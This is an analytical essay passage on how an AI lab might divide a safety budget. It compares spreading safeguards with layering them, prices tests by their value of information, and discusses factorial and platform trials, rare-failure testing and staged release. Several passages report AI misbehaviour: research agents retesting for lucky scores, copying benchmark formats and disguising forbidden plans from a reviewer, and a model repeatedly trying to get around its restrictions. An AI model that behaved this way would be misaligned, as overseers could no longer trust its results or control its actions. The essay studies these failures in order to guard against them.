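The one-third split also loses its advantage if running two options adds a large fixed cost. If that cost is *K* units whatever the shares, the split's largest regret is 4/3 + *K*, which is below T's regret of 2 only if *K* is less than 2/3. At ten million dollars a unit, that is about $6.7 million, and building, testing and staffing a second system could easily cost more. According to CeMMAP's slides, the regret rule doesn't always recommend a split when there are more than two options.

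Research money meets these conditions fairly well, since a lab can fund two projects and stop either one. A lab can also split user traffic, for example by sending some conversations to one monitor and the rest to another. It can't split a single trained model this way, because the changes made in training are present in every conversation. To use T in only two-thirds of cases, the lab would need two versions of its model. This would also save very little, since most of T's cost is a one-time training expense, whereas M's cost rises with the traffic it checks.

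Manski gives carbon emissions as an example of a problem where policy can't be divided. A government could regulate emitters differently, but their emissions all affect the same climate. Similarly, if an AI system escaped human control, even people whose own conversations went through the better safeguard would face the consequences.

Splitting traffic also gives some users less protection than others. Manski notes that societies accept giving everyone the same chance of a treatment, rather than the same treatment, in random tax audits and draft lotteries. A lab would find such a split harder to defend if it already suspected which group was less safe.

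### Spreading is different from layering

Splitting traffic among several safeguards can raise the risk of catastrophe if any use of a flawed safeguard is enough to cause one, because the loss doesn't shrink with that safeguard's share of the traffic. Suppose each of two safeguards has an independent 5% chance of being flawed in this way. If the lab sends all its traffic through one, the risk is 5%. If it sends half through each, it avoids catastrophe only if both are sound, so the risk is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With ten safeguards, each handling a tenth of the traffic, the risk is about 40%.

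Layering sends every case through both safeguards, so that both must be flawed for harm to occur. As with any layers, the benefit depends on how often they fail together:

| Arrangement | Flaws independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Always flawed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard for all cases | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the cases through each | 9.75% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Every case through both | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5% |

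Correlation between flaws makes layering less useful and spreading less dangerous. A lab that calls its safeguards "diversified" could mean either arrangement, although spreading is 39 times as risky as layering when the flaws are independent.

The 9.75% figure holds only if a flawed safeguard is as likely to cause a catastrophe when it handles half the traffic as when it handles all of it. That is plausible if a determined attacker will find the flaw wherever it exists. But if the flaw causes harm only by rare accident, halving the traffic roughly halves the risk. A flawed safeguard with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it handled all the traffic would have about a 5% chance with half, so splitting the traffic between two safeguards would leave the total risk almost unchanged.

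In Manski's x-pox example, patients can't layer treatments because taking both is fatal. Safety measures can also interfere with each other, but a lab can usually combine them. Once it has paid for T, it would normally give everyone the improved model and use M on as much traffic as it can afford, starting with the most dangerous uses. The main objection to layering is that the lab must then pay for every layer in each case.

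### Where should the next unit of budget go?

A lab with many possible measures can build its portfolio one step at a time. At each step, it funds the measure whose next unit of budget would most reduce the portfolio's total expected loss, given everything it has already funded. Suppose that the next $10 million spent on each measure would remove these amounts of expected loss:

| Measure | First $10 million | Second | Third |
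|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| Monitor B, without A | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| Monitor B, once the lab has A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Access limits | 15 | 9 | 5 |

With $30 million, spending everything on monitor A would remove 47 units. A lab that ranked the measures by their separate results might fund A, B and access limits equally. This would remove 51 units, not the 73 the separate results add up to, because B mostly catches what A already catches. A lab that chose step by step would fund A, then access limits, then more of A, and remove 57.

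Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the budget, because the first $10 million spent on access limits does more than the second $10 million spent on measure A. Shared failure modes are another reason to spread it, but only across measures that fail in different ways.

When every measure has diminishing returns, a lab has divided its budget best if moving a little money between any two funded measures would gain nothing. *ReAD* (2026) derives this condition for a different budget, the training text used to teach a model several abilities. A little more text should produce the same weighted gain for every ability that receives any. Once one ability stops improving, more text for it is worth less than text for another.

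The step-by-step method can fail when a measure has a minimum useful scale. Suppose an interpretability programme achieves nothing until it has received $30 million and then removes 60 units. The lab would never start it, because the first $10 million brings no benefit, even though the best mixture of smaller measures would remove only 57 units. With $40 million, the programme and monitor A would remove 90 units, compared with 66 for the smaller measures. Dividing $30 million equally among three such programmes would achieve nothing. A lab therefore has to compare whole projects at their smallest workable size before it compares small additions.

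Labs rarely have numbers like these, but a rough estimate of what a measure would add may be enough to reject a second monitor built on the same model as the first.

### Covering several levels of difficulty

Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, which makes it difficult to decide how to divide a research budget. A graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the possible difficulty of alignment to that of other problems. At the easy end, alignment is trivial or like building the steam engine. At harder levels, it is like the Apollo programme or P versus NP, a famously difficult question in theoretical computer science.

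Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to argue against planning only for the easy levels. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned. He expects labs to succeed if they only have to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect, though he says they could still fail. But he considers the Apollo level quite possible and thinks researchers have seen little evidence against it.

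Hubinger's main reason is that people can still check what current models do. The misaligned behaviour found so far was mostly obvious, often with the model's intentions written out in its reasoning. Checking will become harder when models do work that people can't follow, or hide their aims better. He also worries about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gaining resources and influence helps a model succeed at them. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of causing catastrophic misalignment, the highest of the three routes he considered. He has lowered his estimate for misalignment from pretraining alone from 5–10% to 1–5%.

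Hubinger wrote that labs had done little training of this kind. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model in July 2026 support his concern about long tasks. But that model stated its intentions openly, so its failures are not yet the hidden misalignment he fears most.

His list of research for the harder levels includes interpretability, ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. He also wants safeguards that make it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage safety research, as a second layer in case the rest is not ready in time. He supports using AI to automate alignment research, but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems themselves, partly because they will have to judge the automated work.

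Covering several levels need not mean funding them equally. The lab can multiply the chance of each level by how much the next unit of research would help there. With invented numbers:

| Level | Chance | Fall in catastrophe risk at that level from the next $10 million | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 60% | 0.1 points | 0.06 points |
| Apollo | 35% | 1 point | 0.35 points |
| P versus NP | 5% | 0.1 points | 0.005 points |

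The money should go to the Apollo level. The steam-engine level is more likely, but existing work already covers most of what it needs. The hardest level should get little because it is unlikely and $10 million would hardly change the outcome. If alignment is that hard, slowing AI development might do more good than any research a lab could fund.

These estimates are much less reliable than those for a monitor. *how hard a problem is alignment* points out that anyone using the graph must first work out how much difficulty each label represents. The Apollo comparison also suggests that the work has a large minimum scale, since half the programme's budget would not have put anyone on the Moon. A small lab might do better to concentrate on one hard problem and leave the rest to other groups.

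In the comments on *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, one reader objected that present investment was enough because developers can learn from repeated failures and each aligned model can help supervise a slightly stronger successor. Hubinger agreed that this investment was working for current models. But he feared that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could pass on its own goals, so that one unnoticed failure would undermine later attempts.

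The reader's plan depends on each model being only slightly stronger than the last. Hubinger expected the gap to grow, but another commenter answered that capabilities had risen in a straight line on an index built from benchmark scores. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. His point about models is becoming less true, at least in mathematics, where OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It seems unwise for a lab to wait for clear evidence of the harder levels before funding research on them, because the research may take longer than the time left once that evidence appears.

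### Keeping methods in reserve

A lab may also get more from some methods by saving them for later, especially tests for misalignment, which become less informative once the lab trains against them. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are "better held in reserve", because how well a lab can measure alignment after training depends on what it left out.

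*validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares validating and training against a detector to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks passers-by to translate a phrase will probably find one. If they instead put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first person to walk past will just ask ChatGPT. Training against a detector is like putting up the poster, because the model can learn to pass without becoming aligned.

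Holding a test back from training doesn't help much if the test is weak and alignment is rare, according to the same post. If only 1% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. As with repeated audits, a model that passes is much more likely to be aligned when many attempts succeed. A reserved test is therefore a useful addition to good training but a poor substitute for it. The lab also gives up any improvement the test could have produced in training, so it should reserve the tests that detect problems its training signals miss.

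A reserve can also contain measures that the lab could deploy quickly. Under Anthropic's bumpers approach, for example, a lab changes its plan if training attempts keep failing in consistent ways, which it can do quickly only if another method is ready. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls its approach "anytime", meaning it wants to be able to put safety measures in place quickly if it needs them. It considers powerful AI plausible by 2030, so it concentrates on measures that fit easily into current ways of building models.

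That makes the reserve cheap but may also make it less diverse. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the three techniques closest to current training share most of their failure modes. If a lab's backup measures all resembled its main ones, the backups would be least useful when the main ones failed. The lab might do better to develop one unusual method far enough that its staff could use it at short notice, even if the method is too expensive for everyday use.

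### How much computing power should go to safety?

Besides dividing its safety budget, a lab has to decide how large that budget should be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, October 2026, revised November 2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a regulator divides one lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

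In the baseline, capability research receives 50% of computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, while its computing power doubles every six months. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Some danger builds up each month the lab spends at a given level of capability, and each advance adds more. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, with diminishing returns to computing power. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance can arrive more than 12 months late.

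Under these assumptions, a lab can take computing power from customers to raise safety research's share from 5% to 14.8% throughout, which lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Spending more of it early lowers the risk to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. If the original risk is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

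The extra computing power could also come from capability research. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays better models and the date when capability research no longer needs its computing power. The delay is expensive if customers could use that power at once. Gan finds that slowing capability research is the cheaper source if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of computing power after the 18 months, and that taking from customers is cheaper above that. The threshold is sensitive to some assumptions:

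| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra service loses value to customers faster | 239.9% |
| Extra service loses value to customers more slowly | 42.9% |
| The period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

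Customers can receive at most 95% of computing power, so if the threshold is above that, slowing capability research is cheaper no matter how much they can use. The threshold is that high when research starts with more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that a lab like this should slow capability work to fund safety. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

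Gan also considers a regulator who must commit to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. The shares must stay within the limits under 13 different assumptions about safety research. Gan searched 11,804 combinations, compared the catastrophe risk in each of the 13 cases with the lowest risk any permitted combination could achieve, and chose the combination with the smallest worst-case gap. If customers can use all the freed computing power, the chosen shares are 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. If they can't use any of it, the shares are 41%, 14% and 45%.

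When safety research doesn't also advance capability, not knowing how productive it is makes little difference. In the ten cases of this kind, the fixed rules are never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best informed choice, at any of the three limits on customers' losses that Gan tried. This is partly built into the model, because in those cases the productivity of safety research doesn't change which shares keep losses within the limit. When safety research does advance capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points at the 11.5% limit, because an informed regulator could have chosen more safety research without exceeding the limit.

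A rule with a small regret can still leave a very large risk. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the fixed rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and no other permitted rule does noticeably better. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from assumed risks rather than an estimate. The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so it can help a lab think about how much to spend and when, but not about whether to spend the money on T or M.

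## Which tests are worth running before choosing?

A lab unsure whether to choose T or M can run a test first. The test is worth paying for only if some result would change the lab's choice and the expected saving exceeds the test's cost. Decision theorists call that expected saving the value of information.

### What a test of T is worth

Suppose the lab thinks T's effects are as likely to generalise as not. T's expected loss is then 4.5 and M's is 5.5, so without a test the lab chooses T. If the lab could first learn whether the effects generalise, it would choose T if they do and lose 1, or choose M if they don't and lose 6, for an average loss of 3.5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1 unit, or ten million dollars at the earlier price, and no real test can be worth more.

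Now suppose a test gives the right answer with probability *r* in either state, and the lab does what the test recommends. Its average loss is

½[1*r* + 5(1 − *r*)] + ½[6*r* + 8(1 − *r*)] = 6.5 − 3*r*.

The test is worth the amount by which this falls below 4.5:

| How often the test is right | Average loss if the lab follows it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 0.4 |
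| 95% | 3.65 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 1 |

The 60% test is worth nothing because the lab would adopt T whatever the result. A bad result is evidence that T's effects do not generalise, but it raises the probability of that only from 50% to 60%, which is below the two-thirds at which the lab would change its choice.

A test's value depends on which errors it makes as well as how often it is right. The lab loses 4 units if it wrongly abandons T but only 2 if it wrongly keeps it. A test that caught half of T's failures and never raised a false alarm would be right only 75% of the time, but it would be worth 0.5 units, more than the test that is right 80% of the time in both states.

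Higher stakes can make a mediocre test useless. If T's loss in the bad state were 104 instead of 8, the lab would choose M without a test, and a test could help only by showing that T was safe to adopt. A good result from a test that is right 80% of the time would still leave a 20% chance of losing 104, so the lab would stay with M. The test would have to be right more than 96% of the time to change that choice.

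A lab that can't settle on one probability can repeat the calculation for every value it considers plausible. With the original losses and a range of 50% to 90%, perfect knowledge is worth between 0.4 and 1.33 units, peaking at the flip point. A perfect test would therefore be worth running at any probability in that range if its expense and delay together came to less than 0.4 units. Delay matters because a three-month study of a model that the lab will replace in four months leaves only one month to use the answer.

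### Eight training runs for three techniques

A factorial experiment on three techniques, each present or absent, tests 2³ = 8 combinations, so one replication takes eight training runs.

The lab might add documents about well-behaved AI systems at the end of base training, use inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, and finish with honesty training. It would then give all eight models the same realistic tasks, including cues drawn from each technique's training data, and count harmful actions. With invented results:

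| Documents | Inoculation prompting | Honesty training | Tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20% |
| Yes | No | No | 12% |
| No | Yes | No | 10% |
| No | No | Yes | 14% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6% |

The four models with the documents average 8.75% and the four without them average 12.75%, a difference of 4 points, but the effect depends on whether inoculation prompting is also used. Without inoculation prompting, the documents cut the rate by 7 points (from 17% to 10%). With it, they cut the rate by only 1 point (from 8.5% to 7.5%). A lab that already used inoculation prompting would therefore gain little from adding the documents, even though they cut the rate from 20% to 12% when used alone.

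The lab should decide beforehand whether to measure effects in percentage points or in proportions. A technique that always halves the rate lowers it by 10 points when it starts at 20%, but by only 5 points when it starts at 10%. That difference looks like an interaction if the lab measures in points, even though the proportional effect is the same. In the table, the documents' effect shrinks on either scale.

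Four of the eight models have each technique and four don't, so every run counts towards all three comparisons. Separate experiments with four models on each side would take 24 runs instead of eight. White, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, note that the simplest factorial trial is commonly described as "two trials for the price of one", but warn that such trials are usually too small to detect interactions.

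Measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one technique takes four times as many runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the average effect has a variance of σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. An interaction is the difference between two effects, each based on only four models, so its variance is 2σ². In the example, if σ is 2 points, the 6-point interaction has a standard error of 2.8 points after one replication and 1.6 after three.

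The lab could also run one monitor over the records of all eight models and see what share of each model's harmful actions it caught. This needs no further training, and it would show whether a technique that makes harmful actions rarer also makes them harder to catch.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports a factorial experiment on five changes to the design and training of small language models, none of them a safety technique. One change, a gate on the model's attention layers, improved prediction on its own but had almost no benefit on average across combinations with the other changes.

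Sengupta trained only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, twice each, to save computing power. Skipping combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, no matter how often the researcher repeats the runs. In this design, the gate's measured effect includes any joint effect of the other four changes. With three techniques, training only half the combinations would mix each technique's effect with the interaction between the other two, so a lab that cares about interactions should train all eight models.

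### Why more prompts do not replace more runs

Training runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, because chance affects the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models five times each on the same data, changing only the random seed, and gave each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, though randomness in the answers may explain some of that gap.

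Variation between runs can exceed the error from using a limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model project in which it was roughly twice as large. For image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same model. Drawing ten times as many samples did not narrow the spread between runs.

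If a lab trains *R* models with one technique and gives each of them *N* different prompts, the variance of the average result is approximately

σ²<sub>run</sub>/*R* + σ²<sub>prompt</sub>/(*RN*).

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose models misbehave on about 10% of prompts, and the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points:

| Training runs | Prompts for each model | Standard error |
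|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.8 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while adding three training runs halves it. More prompts are still the right choice when a lab wants to know whether one finished model is safe enough to release. But a lab considering T wants to know what the technique will do to a model it has not trained yet, so the relevant sample size is the number of training runs.

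The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much the outcome varies between repeated runs. In Sengupta's experiment, prediction error varied so little that two runs per combination were enough to detect quite small effects. Safety scores may vary more, which a lab can check by training a few untreated models before it designs the full experiment.

Three replications of the eight-run design would take 24 runs. At 20,000 chip-hours each, as in the alignment pretraining experiment, they would take 480,000 chip-hours and cost just under $1 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is about 0.1 units, well below the 0.4 units that an 80% accurate test of T is worth, but results from small models would have to predict T's effect on the lab's own model with that accuracy. Starting all the runs from one base model and adding the documents late would be much cheaper, but the experiment would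 not show how much the results depend on that base model.

### Platform trials and the RECOVERY example

Factorial experiments suit measures that a lab can combine. A platform trial is often better for alternatives, such as ten ways of penalising reward hacking. It compares many treatments with one shared control group, drops those that do badly and adds new ones as they become available.

The best-known example is the RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020 to test treatments for people hospitalised with Covid-19 in Britain. Doctors needed to know whether steroids helped. Many guidelines advised against them, but in some places half the patients received them.

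The organisers kept the trial simple enough for overstretched hospitals to run. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-page form completed when a patient joined and another at discharge, death or 28 days, whichever came first. National health records supplied most of the other data. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

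The trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to the steroid dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. Adjusted for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). The trial recruited all these patients in under twelve weeks.

The benefit depended heavily on how ill the patients were:

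| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

For patients who needed no oxygen, the result was consistent with either modest benefit or substantial harm. Horby and colleagues chose this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern found afterwards. A lab could similarly decide before a trial to report results for chat, coding and long unsupervised tasks separately.

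By April 2023, according to Buccheri and colleagues, RECOVERY had randomised more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed medical practice. It used a factorial design, assigning some patients to several treatments at once. However, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the first four treatments were in effect competing for patients, which increased the pressure to decide on each one quickly.

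An AI lab could start with twelve techniques, train two models with each and four controls with none, and keep the best four techniques. It could then train six more models with each of those four, plus twelve more controls, for a total of 64 models. Training eight models with each of the twelve techniques, plus sixteen controls, would take 112. The lab should judge the final four techniques only on the later models, to avoid overrating the best one.

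White and colleagues recommend setting the rules for dropping a treatment in advance. A trial may drop a treatment that fails to improve a quick intermediate measure, provided the researchers are confident that any effective treatment would improve it. To declare a treatment effective early, they want convincing evidence on the outcome that matters. Safety benchmarks are a good fit for the role of intermediate measure. It is reasonable to drop a technique that can't improve a relevant benchmark, but a high score is not enough to adopt one.

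A shared control group also creates a problem when a technique joins late, because conditions may have changed since the first controls were tested. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* notes that statisticians disagree on whether to use the older controls. White and colleagues would exclude them. AI labs have even more reason to do so, since a new base model or a revised test environment can suddenly change the untreated failure rate.

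### Changing the shares as results arrive

Researchers usually test a treatment on a small group first, and officials then adopt or reject it for everyone. Manski's adaptive diversification combines testing and choosing. A planner uses the minimax-regret formula to split people between the old policy and the new one, observes the results and recalculates the split for the next group.

In Manski's school example, the new programme starts with 32.5% of pupils. After a year, the planner sees that 90% of them completed their first year of high school. The programme's average must now lie between 0.9 and 3.9 completed years, compared with 2.7 under the existing curriculum, so its share of the next group rises to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 40%. The share rises to 50% and then 70% in the following years, and reaches 100% once the planner knows that the programme averages 3.1 years.

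The same idea makes the x-pox case much less bleak. If people fall ill in two waves, the agency can give each treatment to half of the first wave, see who survives, and give the one that works to everyone in the second wave. Manski stresses that no group has to sacrifice itself for later ones, because each split minimises the maximum regret given what the planner knows at the time.

Manski also objects to the usual statistical test, under which a planner keeps the old policy unless the evidence against it is strong. The test limits how often the planner makes a certain kind of mistake but doesn't account for how much damage the mistake does. A lab that rejected a cheap technique because its benefit was "not statistically significant" would be overlooking how much damage a mistaken rejection could do.

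The method exposes far more people to an unproven option than a small trial would, and it has the same limits as any other split. It best suits a lab choosing between two monitors for ordinary traffic, where each failure does limited harm and the lab can measure failures within days.

### Failures too rare to count

RECOVERY could measure deaths directly because about a quarter of its patients died, but a lab trying to show that a failure is rare needs many trials. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* representative trials without a failure, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If there is one failure, it takes about 47,000.

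Researchers have found ways to learn more from fewer trials. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models trained to avoid specific coding errors, such as comparing passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. Two thousand samples typically contained no failure, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show whether the training helped.

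One method works out how training changed the probability of each next word, then applies that change in reverse, past the original model, until failures become common. It measures the failure rate at that point and extrapolates back to estimate the rate in the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled samples, it could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But it needs a failure that someone has already specified, and access to the model from before and after training.

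A lab also has to consider failures that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate the chance of finding a new kind. If 10,000 test sessions contain 12 such kinds, the chance that the next session will reveal a new one is about 12 in 10,000. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper bound. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, whereas ordinary confidence bounds lose their guarantee when used this way.

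The basic method assumes that test sessions resemble real use, and an extension handles known differences between the two. Neither helps with a difference the lab doesn't know about. The bound also applies only to how often a new kind of failure will appear, not to how bad it will be.

Even efficient testing becomes impractical when the failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, so testing 10,000 copies continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

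Butler and Finelli then examine two possible ways around this problem. Engineers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improving trend, but in the programs the paper analysed, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years. Engineers can also combine several programs, but they can multiply the failure rates only if the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would believe their system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

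Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day, and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only about 1.3 years. This exception applies to AI better than to aircraft, because a lab can run many thousands of copies of a model at once and a short answer takes seconds. A lab can plausibly test a chatbot on a hundred million simple requests.

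Catastrophes are less likely to come from simple requests than from long projects in which an agent has real access to computer systems. If each project lasts a week, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million agent-weeks. A lab running 100,000 agents at once would need 30 weeks, by which time it might have replaced the model. It would also have to make the projects representative without giving the agents anything dangerous to damage, and stop them from recognising the test.

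Butler and Finelli also conclude that experiments can settle which of two design methods is more effective only where failures are fairly common. If M prevents more of the frequent failures than T does, a lab still has to extrapolate to conclude that M would prevent more of the rare, disastrous ones. Testing is still useful for ruling out measures that don't work at all. For the rare failures, the lab has to rely more on arguments about what a failing model could physically do, such as whether it can reach the internet.

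### When experiments become cheap

AI agents can now design and run many of these experiments. Chen and colleagues put the inference cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers they paid. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while the same number of human hours would cost $36,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used to train and test the models.

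Small experiments are much easier to justify when agents can run them. A test worth only 0.01 units, or $100,000, was hardly worth organising when it took a human team several months, but may be worthwhile when agents can run it over a weekend. Labs can also afford the repeated runs and full factorial designs that researchers often skip. Agents mostly save labour, so they make little difference to the cost of experiments that require training a frontier model.

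Several weak tests can also be useful together. The 60% test of T was worth nothing on its own, but if two independent 60% tests both give a bad result, the probability that T's effects do not generalise rises to 69%, just enough for the lab to choose M. The pair is worth 0.04 units, or $400,000. If both tests use the same small model and benchmark, however, they may be wrong for the same reason. The second then adds little, and even many more like it would not replace one test in more realistic conditions.

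Automated researchers also try to raise their scores without improving anything. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent retested the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these tactics. Only retesting ever worked, and only one retested method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

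The 2.4% rate probably understates the problem among the methods a lab adopts, because the lab adopts only the winners, and cheating is most common where it improves the score. A lab can easily remove the advantage of lucky repeats by scoring each method by its average over a fixed number of new runs. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs. A lab should therefore have separate people or systems repeat any result it plans to act on, using tests the original agents could not see.

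Labs that rely on cheap experiments also tend to study problems that give quick answers. Training with Chen and colleagues' methods took about half an hour, whereas some serious failures may appear only during days of independent work. A lab that lets the number of published results guide its budget may spend too much on failures that already have a benchmark.

### Release as an experiment

Releasing a model to a few people is also a test. It uses real tasks and gives the model fewer signs that it is being evaluated. OpenAI discovered through such a release that its long-running model kept trying to get around restrictions.

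Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million requests. A test with 30,000 trials would miss it 99.7% of the time. If the lab instead releases the model to 1% of 700 million users and each makes one request in the first week, there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure. This lets the lab learn about a bad answer that staff can notice and correct while 99% of users are still unexposed, but if the failure is a catastrophe, the release has about a 50% chance of causing one.

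A first week with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. After seven million requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about one in 2.3 million, and at that rate full release would produce 300 failures a week. The bound applies only if the first users resemble later ones, and employees and invited developers may not. Attackers may wait until more people have access.

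A lab can learn more from a limited release by choosing users at random and giving different groups different monitors. It can also run a second monitor that records what it would have flagged but blocks nothing. That leaves the existing protection in place and shows how often the two monitors flag the same actions.

The lab should decide before the release what result would stop it. In the RECOVERY trial, the committee that chose when to stop recruiting for dexamethasone did not know how well the treatments were working, while a separate committee monitored the data. A product team that wants to launch is not well suited to judge whether an odd incident is a warning, so the lab could give that decision to people outside the team.

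Limiting the number of users does little to contain a failure that could do enormous damage through one account. For such failures, the lab should first restrict what the model can reach, then add network access, credentials and longer unsupervised tasks one at a time.
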